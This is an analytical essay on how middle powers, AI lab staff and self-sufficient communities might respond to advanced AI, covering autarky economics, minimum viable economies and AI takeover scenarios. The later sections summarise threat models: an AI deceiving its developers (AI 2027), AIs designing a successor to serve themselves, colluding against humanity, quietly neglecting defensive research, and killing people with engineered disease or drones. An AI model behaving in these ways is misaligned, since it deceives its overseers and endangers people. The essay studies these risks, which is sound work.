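Most countries have no company that can build the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expects AI to disrupt these countries and bring them few gains. Leicht focuses mainly on middle powers, fairly rich countries such as Canada, Japan and the members of the European Union. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (80,000 Hours, 2026), Leicht says their people might have better and cheaper products than ever, but if the American lead in AI kept growing, their governments would eventually be unable to refuse a demand for land, a mineral or a military base.

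They could leave this relationship by building a frontier model together. Leicht estimates that this would cost roughly $500 billion over four years, a figure based on "educated guesses", and expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. A broad alliance could afford it, but each government would have to borrow for a project with no clear customers.

The project would also depend on the United States, the country it was meant to escape. Leicht thinks it would need around three million advanced American chips, and American coding agents to help its engineers get started. The US government could withhold both, raise tariffs or stop sharing intelligence. A week before the interview, it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models. Leicht doubts it would export chips after that so Europeans could build their own. The alliance might have to threaten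 to hold back Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips, which American AI companies need. Leicht thinks all this probably won't happen.

Leicht would rather see middle powers make themselves hard to replace. They could build data centres and rent them to American companies in return for equal access to new models, and stop foreign buyers from acquiring their robotics factories and chip suppliers cheaply. Leicht prefers contracts with companies to treaties with Washington, because a company with billions invested in Europe would lobby against cutting Europe off. This is close to Hirschman's idea of voice backed by the possibility of exit. The strategy's weakness is that the United States has good reason to build the same factories at home, and better AI would help it do so.

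Either plan would protect these countries from American pressure better than from loss of control over AI. A European model could escape its makers just as an American one could, and adding another competitor might lead every developer to rush. Dutch chipmaking machines give the Netherlands some influence over people who need chips, but they would give it none over an AI that could make its own chips.

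### Should worried staff leave AI companies?

The workers with the most influence over AI are probably the researchers who build it. The best are so scarce that companies have offered them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). In October Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped create modern AI, asked those who put safety first to leave the leading companies.

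Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, admits he spent years explaining away the risks so he could keep doing work he loved. He thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it can conflict with their main goal of shipping the next model, though he grants that staff have information and resources that outsiders lack. He also rejects the argument that each company must win because its rivals would be less responsible. People who leave could go to LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to build safer AI, which has more than $200 million in commitments from Canada and Germany.

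Hirschman's railway example suggests a reason to stay. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic* names eight people who left OpenAI in 2024 and criticised its direction or its approach to safety, and each departure left one fewer critic inside the company. Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI, partly over safety, and their exit added a competitor to the race. Insiders can shape the models directly. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes his plan to do this by helping to design the character of Anthropic's model Claude.

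An insider might also notice a dangerous turning point and warn everyone. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this idea sympathetically but gives reasons to doubt that it would work. Companies would probably restrict the crucial information to senior staff, a whistleblower gets only one chance, and the evidence would have to be clear enough for others to act on.

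Whether leaving gives people bargaining power depends largely on their job. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Robert O'Callahan left Google rather than help design faster AI chips. Both withdrew work that their employers needed. A safety tester who leaves may instead remove a safeguard, so Bengio's advice seems better for the chip designer than for the tester. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) explains how Joe Benton avoided this problem by moving to METR, an independent organisation that tests AI companies' systems.

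Coxon's resignation had an unusually large effect. Others had left with similar warnings, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that this time prominent colleagues who were staying agreed in public. *'Gambling with our lives'* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes staff at several companies organising in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and the heads of rival companies joined him. Much as in Leipzig, a public departure encouraged people who had not left to speak up.

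Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, treats it as obvious that such resignations work. The timing suggests that Coxon's did, but many people were already alarmed. In July, 1,224 employees of the leading companies had asked the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of AI, in a letter reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Five days before Coxon left, OpenAI had admitted that it was less and less able to monitor its systems, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026). Resignations also lose their novelty. When David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit a few weeks later, he called his own announcement "something of a cliché", quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

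People who stayed have won some concessions too. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that researchers had criticised. Employees also say they pushed the company towards accepting regulation, though OpenAI says its policy follows from what its technology can do. Then OpenAI fired three safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. They dispute its account, and Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably pretexts. Either way, a company can fire a few outspoken employees more easily than a few hundred.

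Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, opposes making unilateral quitting the main strategy. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says his first choice is a pause that all companies and governments agree on, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he wants to keep open the option of those companies racing ahead and using their lead for safety work. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) replies that this is in practice the same plan that Suhail, an American tech entrepreneur, proposed in a much more domineering tone, because in both plans the supposed good guys speed up to stay ahead of the bad ones.

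Companies could also pause AI development conditionally. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop training more capable models, move its staff to safety work and products, and resume training if nobody follows. The plebeians left on similar terms. The company would find it hard to judge whether its rivals had really stopped, because the evidence would be ambiguous.

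Staff could do much the same by striking, which Alexander recommends in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*. US law protects even two employees who act together over working conditions. It doesn't protect a strike over safety in general, but a company would struggle to replace dozens of top researchers at once. Staff at rival companies might also agree to refuse the same dangerous project. Executives fear that antitrust law forbids them from making such a deal. Alexander thinks employees would have more freedom, though he admits some versions may be borderline legal.

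Alexander warns that AI could start making these researchers obsolete as soon as next year. He suggests that they use their leverage to demand, among other things, independent evaluators with the same access as employees. These evaluators would be a little like the Roman tribunes, whose office outlasted the walkout that created it. But the Roman people could walk out again to support the tribunes. If AI takes over the research, the staff who secured the evaluators' access might have no way to defend it.

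## Could a separate human economy support itself?

People whose work no longer gave them bargaining power might still manage without the companies and machines that had replaced them. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues this in the blog post *In Praise of Job Destruction*, responding to the fear that a few owners of AI will take all the wealth and let everyone else starve. Suppose robots pick all the fruit and sew all the clothes, and the robots' owners share nothing. The farm and textile workers who lost their jobs would still want fruit and clothes, and would still know how to produce them. Huemer asks how the owners would stop them from going back to the old methods and trading with each other.

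According to the autarky argument, if AI makes human work nearly worthless to the wider economy, people can go on working for one another and live about as well as before. The argument doesn't depend on whoever controls the machines being generous, or on the machines having any use for what people make.

A better-known argument, based on comparative advantage, does depend on AI having a reason to trade with people. In *AGI will not make labor worthless*, Maxwell Tabarrok notes that a surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from surgery. He expects very capable AI to trade with people for the same reason, since its capacity will also be limited. Readers replied that this guarantees people work but not enough pay to buy food. One added that the resources that keep a worker alive might produce more if they were used to run AI instead.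 Both replies are about what people could earn from AI, so they don't count against a plan in which people stop selling to it.

Huemer's version has a different gap, which is that workers who lose their jobs to robots seldom own the land they worked on. A fruit picker, for example, usually couldn't keep using the orchard, because it belongs to someone else and the robots now work there. Huemer also says that robot farms need customers, so ordinary people must have the money to buy the fruit. But the orchard's owner could make money without selling fruit, by cutting down the trees and leasing the land to a data centre.

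### How Restrepo's model sets wages

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models a version of the autarky argument mathematically. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of useful work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing power. In the model, computing power then grows without limit while the number of people stays the same.

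Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing food and energy is probably bottleneck work, while crafts and hospitality are probably supplementary. In the paper, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. The paper's slides give an example of why people and machines don't simply divide this work between them. If machines made all the bread and people made all the wine, the supply of bread would keep growing while the supply of wine stood still.

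Once a machine can do a job, employing a person saves the computing power that the machine would have used. Restrepo therefore measures skills in compute-equivalent units (CEU). A person's CEU is the computing power it would take to replace them in whichever of their tasks needs the most. Their pay is then

W = A × CEU

where W is the wage and A is the extra output that the economy gets from one more unit of computing power.

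In an invented example, a machine would need 1 unit of computing power to replace an hour of a nurse's record-keeping and 1,000 units to replace an hour she spends calming frightened patients. She is most useful calming patients, so her CEU is 1,000. If a unit of computing power adds 5 cents to output, she earns $50 an hour. If better software halved the computing power needed for every kind of work, her CEU would fall to 500, but each unit would add 10 cents, so she would still earn $50. She would earn less if software improved mainly at calming patients.

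Machines may never take over some supplementary work, but that wouldn't make it well paid. People would keep doing it only because their labor cost less than the computing power needed to replace them.

The wage formula doesn't include the number of machines. Before AGI, computers make workers more productive, so both contribute to growth. Afterwards, if all work is bottleneck work, total output is

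Y = A × (Q + total human CEU)

where Q is the machines' computing power. Adding machines raises output, but the extra income goes to whoever owns them. Wages settle at a fixed level, and labour's share of all income shrinks towards zero. That share is total human CEU divided by the sum of human CEU and Q.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the lower figure, 8 billion people together perform 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second. People would then earn about 7% of all income if machines performed 10²⁷ operations a second, and about 0.008% if machines performed 10³⁰. At the higher figure, those shares would be 89% and 0.8%, so the uncertainty mostly affects how soon the share collapses. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴.

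Workers could earn a tiny share of total income without being poor. Suppose wages came to $60 trillion a year in both cases, roughly what the world pays now. Using the lower figure for the brain, total income would be about $810 trillion with machines at 10²⁷ and about $750,000 trillion at 10³⁰. In the larger economy, workers' spending would have almost no effect on what was produced.

### A zone without AGI

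Restrepo also uses the autarky argument to conclude that average wages would be at least as high with AGI as before it. Suppose a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced everything in the old way. The model assumes constant returns to scale, so an economy with a thousandth of the workers produces a thousandth of the output. Each person in the zone would therefore produce as much as the average worker did in the old economy.

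Meanwhile, the wider economy would lose what those workers had been adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their wages. Restrepo assumes that competition already maximizes total output, so moving the workers to the zone can't raise it. Their wages must therefore have been at least as high as the value of what they would produce there.

This proof assumes that people could move, even if nobody does. If workers could not recreate the old economy, the proof would no longer rule out average wages falling below their old level.

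The result is also less reassuring than it may seem. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power. In *Discussion*, their response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain starting from today's partly automated economy. They add that the owners of AI might become powerful enough to change how pay is set, so that workers no longer earned the value their work added. Even in Restrepo's model, some workers lose. If software is what holds automation back, pay for a skill drops suddenly when machines learn the last task that only people with that skill could do.

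The proof also implies that nobody needs to take refuge in the zone to make a living while wages outside it stay above the old level. If wages fell below that level, people would have good reason to set up a zone, so something would have to be stopping them. The most likely obstacle is that they would need more than their own labour.

### Competing for land, energy and materials

Restrepo acknowledges this obstacle. If the economy also relies on other finite resources, the zone has to compete for them with the AGI economy, and the proof fails. Caselli and Manning (2017) found a similar obstacle in *Robot Arithmetic*. In their models, new technology raises average wages under constant returns, as long as machines don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. But if building robots required a rare earth, the gains might go to whoever owned it.

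Scarcity also leads to the absolute disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues warn of. As AI systems bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials, necessities cost more even as total output grows. Producers also gradually stop making resource-intensive goods for people, and the supply chains behind those goods break down. Virtual entertainment might stay cheap because it takes mostly thought to produce, so a person could have excellent games but not enough food.

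The autarky argument is a partial answer to whether a separate human economy could support itself. If companies stopped making shoes for people, cobblers could make them for their neighbours. But the cobblers would need leather, and therefore cattle and land to graze them on.

Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling too low to live on within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. In the past, wages could not stay that low for long, because workers died and the shortage of labour pushed pay back up. AI removes this limit if it can work for less than a human needs to survive. According to a summary of a talk by the economist Anton Korinek, *The economics of transformative AI*, land was scarce and people were easy to replace until industry made labour the scarce resource, and AI could reverse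 that.

How far wages fall depends on the share of income that goes to land. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, notes that natural resources receive a fairly small share of output today, so their scarcity should affect wages only weakly unless the economy changes a great deal. Under Barnett's formula, a thousandfold increase in workers and machines on the same land, with no change in technology, lowers wages by about 29% if land receives 5% of income and by 87% if it receives 30%. The formula assumes that land's share stays fixed, but it could rise steeply if land became the one thing AI couldn't make more of.

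A separate community could also run short of tools. Trammell shows that if equipment becomes much more productive without people than with them, investors will move their money out of the tools that human workers use. Wages can then fall even when land is plentiful. The community would have to own its tools, such as tractors, and be able to replace them.

Restrepo replies to the concern about scarcity that AI may expand the supply of energy and usable land. Restrepo also argues that even if it doesn't, people's wages and rents together would still rise, because people own land as well as their own labour. That may be true of people as a group, but those who own no land would receive no rent.

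Even if Barnett's argument is right, autarky could still work for a community that kept its own farmland. He argues that wages fall because huge numbers of AI workers share a fixed amount of land, so an extra worker adds very little. A community with its own fields would not be crowded in this way, and low wages elsewhere wouldn't reduce its harvest. Its survival would then depend on whether it could keep the fields.

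### An invented example of one hectare

Suppose a hectare of farmland earns a farmer $2,000 a year, and a company would pay $20,000 a year to put machines on it. A tenant farmer would have to leave, because the landlord could get far more rent from the company than the farm earns. A farmer who owned the land would still owe property tax. At 5% interest, the hectare would be worth about $40,000 as farmland but $400,000 as a site for machines. A 1% property tax would therefore rise from $400 to $4,000 a year, twice what the farm earns.

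A careful buyer would allow for the tax and offer about $333,000, but the tax would still be $3,333. Without that allowance, the tax exceeds the farm's income once the machines are more than five times as profitable as crops, so they don't have to be ten times as profitable. American solar developers already often offer farmers several times what the land would rent for as cropland.

Nobody has robbed the farmer, who could sell the land and live on $20,000 a year in interest. But whenever a member of the community makes this sensible choice, the others lose the food grown on that hectare. Those who refuse to sell face the same tax bill the next year.

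Rising food prices might keep the farmer in business. If machines took over enough farmland, food would become scarcer and its price would rise until growing it paid as well as using the land for machines. The farmer could then afford the tax, but customers who lived on wages might not be able to afford the food.

### Who would protect the land?

Governments could tax farmland based on what it earns as a farm, as American states already do in various ways. This would bring the tax in the example back down to $400. But the government would give up $3,600 a year per hectare, or $36 million for a 10,000-hectare community, and a later government might want the money. The Amish have kept their exemptions, but under a government that voters could still influence.

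The community could also put its land in a trust that is not allowed to sell it, much as the founders of Tegmark's human-only zones agreed never to sell to machines. This would stop individual members from selling their plots, though they would still owe the tax.

Such a rule protects people only while the law behind it stays in force. Treaties had reserved land for Native American nations, but in 1887 Congress began to divide much of it into private plots. For an initial period, usually 25 years, the owners could not sell their plots and paid no tax on them. A 1906 law let officials end that protection early, and many families then sold their land or lost it over unpaid taxes. The government also let settlers claim land that it called surplus. By 1934, Native American landholdings had fallen from about 56 million hectares to 19 million.

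The community could instead pay the tax from investments. If it sold one of every six hectares for $400,000 and earned 5% on the money, the $20,000 a year would exactly cover the tax on the other five. But if land prices then doubled, the tax would double while the interest stayed the same. The community would need investments that grew with the AI economy, such as shares in the companies bidding for its land. Owning them would be a sensible precaution for people who had disengaged from AI, but their economy would no longer be supporting itself.

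Shares would probably be safer than a government payment. The economist Alex Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people living on a basic income would depend on whoever was in power, whereas shareholders would have property rights. Choosing the shares would be difficult, because today's leading AI company could fail while an obscure robotics firm took over its business. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns, but that would also need a government willing to keep sharing them.

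During a slow loss of control, courts and land registries might keep working for years, so a trust, a tax exemption and some shares could give a community a good deal more time. A community that had fully seceded would owe no property tax, but it could not ask an outside court to remove a trespasser, and an indifferent AI might take the land by force.

### The smallest economy that could make what it needs

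Restrepo's zone recreates the old global economy on a smaller scale, but not every industry can be scaled down. A thousandth of a country's farmers can run a thousandth of its farms, but a chip factory can't operate at a thousandth of its size. Trammell thinks specialisation adds little, since similar countries don't gain much output when they open their borders to trade with each other. But a country of many millions already has people in most trades, unlike a town of 5,000.

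In *The Toaster Project* (2011), the British designer Thomas Thwaites describes trying to build a copy of a £3.94 electric toaster from raw materials. The original had about 400 parts. His copy took nine months and cost more than £1,000, even though he used a microwave oven to smelt some of the iron. The copy worked for about five seconds on mains electricity before it burned out.

Basic tools are easier to make, especially with scrap metal. In the 1980s the American hobbyist Dave Gingery wrote manuals on building a lathe and other workshop machines, starting with a charcoal furnace to melt scrap aluminium. A lathe can make many of the parts for another lathe, and abandoned cars would supply steel for a long time. Precision bearings and hard cutting tools would be more difficult to make because they need special steels and accurate grinding.

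Some medicines are much harder to make than others. When insulin ran short in Shanghai during the Second World War, the refugees Eva and Viktor Saxl learned to extract it from the pancreases of water buffalo. They kept Eva and at least 200 other people with diabetes alive, but they had a laboratory, a textbook and the slaughterhouses of a city with several million people. In Oxford in 1941, scientists who were growing penicillin mould in ceramic pots gave the drug to Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe infection. He began to recover, but the penicillin ran out within days, even though they reused some they had extracted from his urine, and he died.

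Electronics would be the hardest goods to make. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an engineer, made a chip with about 100 transistors in his parents' garage, using second-hand equipment and bought materials. A modern phone processor has more than 10 billion. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on thousands of suppliers.

Estimates of the smallest workable population differ widely, depending on the way of life assumed. In 2020 the researcher Jean-Marc Salotti calculated that 110 people might be enough to survive on Mars. He compared the hours of work a settlement would need with the hours its members could supply, assuming that they would share equipment and keep their technology simple. In 2010 the novelist Charles Stross guessed that maintaining present-day technology takes between 100 million and a billion people. Nobody has tested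 his estimate or Salotti's.

North Korea comes closer to a test, since it has more than 20 million people and an official policy of self-reliance. Its farms depended on electric pumps, tractors and chemical fertiliser, all of which needed imported fuel or parts. When cheap supplies from the Soviet Union and China shrank in the 1990s, harvests collapsed, and famine killed hundreds of thousands of people. Floods and bad government made the famine worse, so it doesn't prove that 20 million people are too few to support themselves. But it suggests that losing a few imports could be disastrous for a community that is otherwise self-sufficient.

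As a rough guess, a few thousand people with good land could feed themselves, keep simple machines running on scrap, and treat injuries and some infections. Reliably producing antibiotics, vaccines, electric motors and radios might take several million people with mines and a chemical industry. Probably only a large alliance of countries could make advanced chips. Automation could reduce the number of people needed in each case, as it does for the Australian society in *Manna*, but the community would then have to keep its own machines under control.

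A small community could get through a limited rogue AI emergency lasting months on stored medicines and spare parts. Surviving for decades would be much harder. Solar panels can work for more than 25 years, but the inverters that convert their output to mains current often fail within about 15, and replacing them requires chips. A self-sufficient economy would need millions of people, mines and chemical plants, which would be impossible to hide from hostile AI.

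## Would an AI in control leave isolated people alone?

A community that an AI could easily find might still survive, either because the AI had no reason to attack it or because no attack could reach everyone. Some researchers think people are too scattered for any enemy to kill them all. Others think even an AI with no interest in people would kill the last of them by accident.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

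In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, researchers at the American think tank RAND, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out, then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

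Vermeer's team concluded that even a war that used every nuclear warhead would probably leave survivors, because people live in too many places. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team still judged engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle for the AI would be that some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, so it would have to reach them in some other way. Ordinary climate change would leave habitable places, perhaps near the poles, but deliberate heating with much stronger greenhouse gases might not.

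To cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt that as a goal and gain control of physical systems that could bring it about. It would have to hide what it was doing for long enough and persuade people to help it. It would also have to keep itself running without people, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all these capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

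The study gives withdrawal some support, since a village already isolated when an epidemic began would be safer than one that closed its roads a week later. But it is more reassuring about the species than about any particular village, because humanity could recover from 800,000 survivors even though 9,999 of every 10,000 people would be dead. An isolated village would also be safe from a hostile AI only while the AI had no robots to send after it.

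### Taking control without killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It saw no reason why an AI much smarter than the researchers would limit itself to the three methods they examined. It also argued that killing everyone was the wrong threshold, because people who seize power seldom do so by killing everyone they mean to rule.

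The Observatory's example is the German invasion of the Netherlands in 1940. By its count, the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million, and the country surrendered. Including soldiers who had died in the days before would still keep the share well under 0.1%. An AI with this kind of control could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

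The occupation supports this argument better than the surrender does. The occupiers used Dutch population records to find Jews and deported about 107,000 of them, of whom only about 5,000 survived. Roughly 25,000 others went into hiding, and perhaps two-thirds of them survived, so hiding was much safer than obeying. But people in hiding depended on neighbours for food, and they only had to last until Allied armies arrived, whereas after an AI takeover there might be no other army to wait for.

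### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario of an AI takeover, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), has two endings. In the race ending, a fictional American company has evidence that its best AI is deceiving it, but keeps using the AI because a Chinese rival is two months behind.

By 2028 the AI's successor is advising most senior officials in Washington. The United States and China set up special economic zones where AI directs the building of robot factories, and by the end of the year these produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their leading AIs with a shared system, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both countries, but the two AIs have designed it to serve themselves. Meanwhile, people have cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income. Those who are still frightened can complain online, but their complaints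 have no effect.

By early 2030 robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 gets permission to expand into the areas where people live, and for about three months it builds around them, covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. Then it decides that people are too much of an obstacle and kills almost all of them with engineered diseases. Drones kill the few who are left, such as preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

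Consensus-1 behaves like an indifferent AI while there is empty space to build on. When the space runs out it turns hostile, though not out of any grudge. A family on a remote prairie farm would have noticed little until 2030, because the first zones were elsewhere. Distance would have delayed the factories' arrival, but it would not have lengthened the family's lives, because Consensus-1 kills almost everyone at once.

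Kokotajlo and Lifland's team describe this as one of many possible futures and say their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. They don't explain how the drones would find every bunker. Kokotajlo has since admitted that real events would probably be messier and that the team was under pressure to keep the story short. A messier war might leave more survivors, but it would also do more damage to the places where they lived.

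### Would the defenders have AI of their own?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says he thinks the killing in this scenario is far too easy. He objects that the attacker gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are today. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can surely put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

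His main example is disease. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of four, telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it by three, and a modest boost to the immune system could cut it by one and a half. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. Monitoring the environment for unfamiliar viruses would also make it hard to infect people worldwide without being noticed.

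Buterin thinks an AI that already held a strong position would hesitate to start such a war if its attack were likely to fail even partly, though he doesn't expect people to win outright. The defences he proposes would protect more than a few hobbyists only under three conditions. Local authorities outside the AI's control would have to run physical security. The AI would have to be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. And it must not dominate the news and social media so thoroughly that nobody wanted to defend themselves. He is more optimistic about the second condition than most security experts, because he expects developers with good AI tools to find the flaws in their software before releasing it. To help meet the third, he wants people to have AI that is loyal to them and runs on their own devices.

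Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He imagines that the leading companies have bought, merged with or crushed their rivals by 2028, so the second-strongest AI that Buterin relies on either doesn't exist or is on the wrong side. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, adds in a comment that the defences would come from AIs, which could fail to invent any defence that threatened to block a takeover, or could supply a poor version of it.

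The company's staff might notice that their AI was neglecting defensive research. Tom Davidson, who also studies AI takeover, suggests they could ask human experts for the best ideas and check whether the AI had missed any. Kokotajlo doubts they would act on what they found, since people can rarely agree on whether an organisation is being wicked or just has different priorities.

Kokotajlo also argues that surviving the first attack would not be enough. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the combined industries of the United States and China. Buterin would answer that the American police and military need not all run on one system. Lukas Finnveden replies in the comments that several separate AIs could all have bad goals, and might then join forces against humanity and divide what they won.

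The two men disagree less than this suggests. Buterin writes that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead of the rest, which is the situation Kokotajlo expects. Kokotajlo grants that slower progress would leave more time to build defences. He would also feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of one another and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. They mainly disagree about whether people would have a capable AI on their side when they needed it.

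A community that withdrew from AI would give up the defence that Buterin recommends. It would have to rely on outsiders who still had trustworthy systems, much as the Amish rely on the state police. In a limited rogue AI emergency, such outsiders would exist, and the community would benefit from their virus monitoring and drone defences. In the race ending, there would be no outsiders able to help.

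One commenter, Viliam, argues that an AI could simply ignore people who managed to stay hidden underground for decades, because they would give themselves away if they ever tried to do anything. This is encouraging for people who only want a quiet life, since even a hostile AI would have little reason to keep searching for them. But they would not be safe if the AI wanted to build on the ground above them.

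### How side effects could kill survivors

Vermeer writes that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but the team did not study an AI economy that simply kept growing. AISafety.info, an educational site run by specialists and volunteers, argues in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* that such growth would be enough to cause extinction. The site is responding to forecasters who pointed out that many people already live in remote, harsh places where an AI might have no reason to hunt them.

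AISafety.info accepts that isolated people might pose no threat, but argues that an industrial civilisation can expand until it runs short of matter and energy in the solar system, whereas a nuclear explosion has a limited radius and an epidemic burns out. An AI might cover the Earth with data centres and power plants, take all the Sun's energy, or dismantle the planet for raw materials. People can survive in deserts and on ice, but not in most of the conditions that would suit machines.

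Waste heat is the easiest of these side effects to calculate. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, including the energy that lights a room or moves a car. World energy use averages about 20 trillion watts, or 20 terawatts (TW). Spread over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres, that comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre (W/m²). *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives the same figure. The planet absorbs about 240 W/m² from the Sun, so at present this heat hardly matters.

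It would matter after enough doublings. Six doublings would raise today's 0.04 W/m² to about 2.5 W/m², and ten would raise it to about 40 W/m². For comparison, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) puts the warming effect of the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air at 2.37 W/m², and that of all the main long-lived greenhouse gases at 3.58 W/m².

Balbi and Lingam convert waste heat into warming with a simple formula:

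ΔT = T × [(1 + 4Q / (S × (1 − A)))^(1/4) − 1]

Here ΔT is the warming, T is the Earth's average surface temperature (288 kelvin, or about 15°C), Q is the waste heat, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,361 W/m²), and A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects (0.3). The formula contains a fourth root because a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If Q is 40 W/m², the part inside the round brackets is 1.168, its fourth root is about 1.04, and the warming is between 11 and 12°C.

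| Doublings from today | Energy use | Waste heat | Warming before feedbacks | Time at 2% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 TW | 0.04 W/m² | 0.01°C | – |
| 6 | 1,300 TW | 2.5 W/m² | 0.8°C | 210 years |
| 8 | 5,100 TW | 10 W/m² | 3°C | 280 years |
| 10 | 20,000 TW | 40 W/m² | 11°C | 350 years |
| 12 | 82,000 TW | 160 W/m² | 40°C | 420 years |

Feedbacks are changes that warming sets off. For example, melting ice exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight, and warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. The best estimate for greenhouse gases is that feedbacks more than double the original warming. If they did the same here, ten doublings would raise the average temperature by more than 20°C. The oceans would delay part of the rise because they warm slowly.

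At ordinary rates of growth, all this is centuries away, and a human civilisation would face it too. Balbi and Lingam find that a technological society whose energy use grew by about 1% a year would make a planet like the Earth uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years. An AI could speed this up. The robot economy in *AI 2027* would double in about a year, and if its energy use kept pace, it would grow from today's human level to about 4,000 times that in about twelve years.

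Living far from the factories would help a little at first. According to UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, waste heat already averages 0.39 W/m² over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe, many times the global average. People near the factories would therefore notice the heat first, and people near the poles or high in the mountains could live outdoors for longest. Some of those places might be bearable even after ten doublings, which fits Vermeer's expectation that people would move to the poles. Two more doublings, which would take only two years in a fast-growing machine economy, would probably make those places unbearable too.

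The calculation does not apply to sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, because that sunlight turns into heat whether or not a solar panel uses it first. Panels add heat only if they are darker than what they cover. Suppose a square metre of pale desert receives 200 watts of sunlight on average and reflects 70. A panel that reflects only 20 adds 50 watts of heat, more than the 40 watts of electricity it would make at 20% efficiency. Over a dark forest that reflects 30 watts, the same panel would add only 10.

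An AI that ran on solar power would therefore heat the planet less, but it would run out of land. Covering all the dry land on Earth with panels of that kind would supply about 5,500 TW, which is about eight doublings. People might survive the average warming at that point, but they would have nowhere to grow food. To get more energy without also covering the oceans, the AI would need nuclear power or sunlight collected in space. If it also used the energy in space, the heat would stay there, and the Earth might be spared for a while.

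Nobody knows whether an AI would want to grow like this. AISafety.info lists several ways people could survive, including if a takeover were stopped partway through or if the AI cared about them just a little. An AI might also dislike rapid expansion, but if there were several AIs and even one wanted to expand, the others would have to restrain it.

### The price of sparing people

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for people would kill them for several independent reasons. The AI could use the energy in living things. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligent AI might build another, and he thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever.

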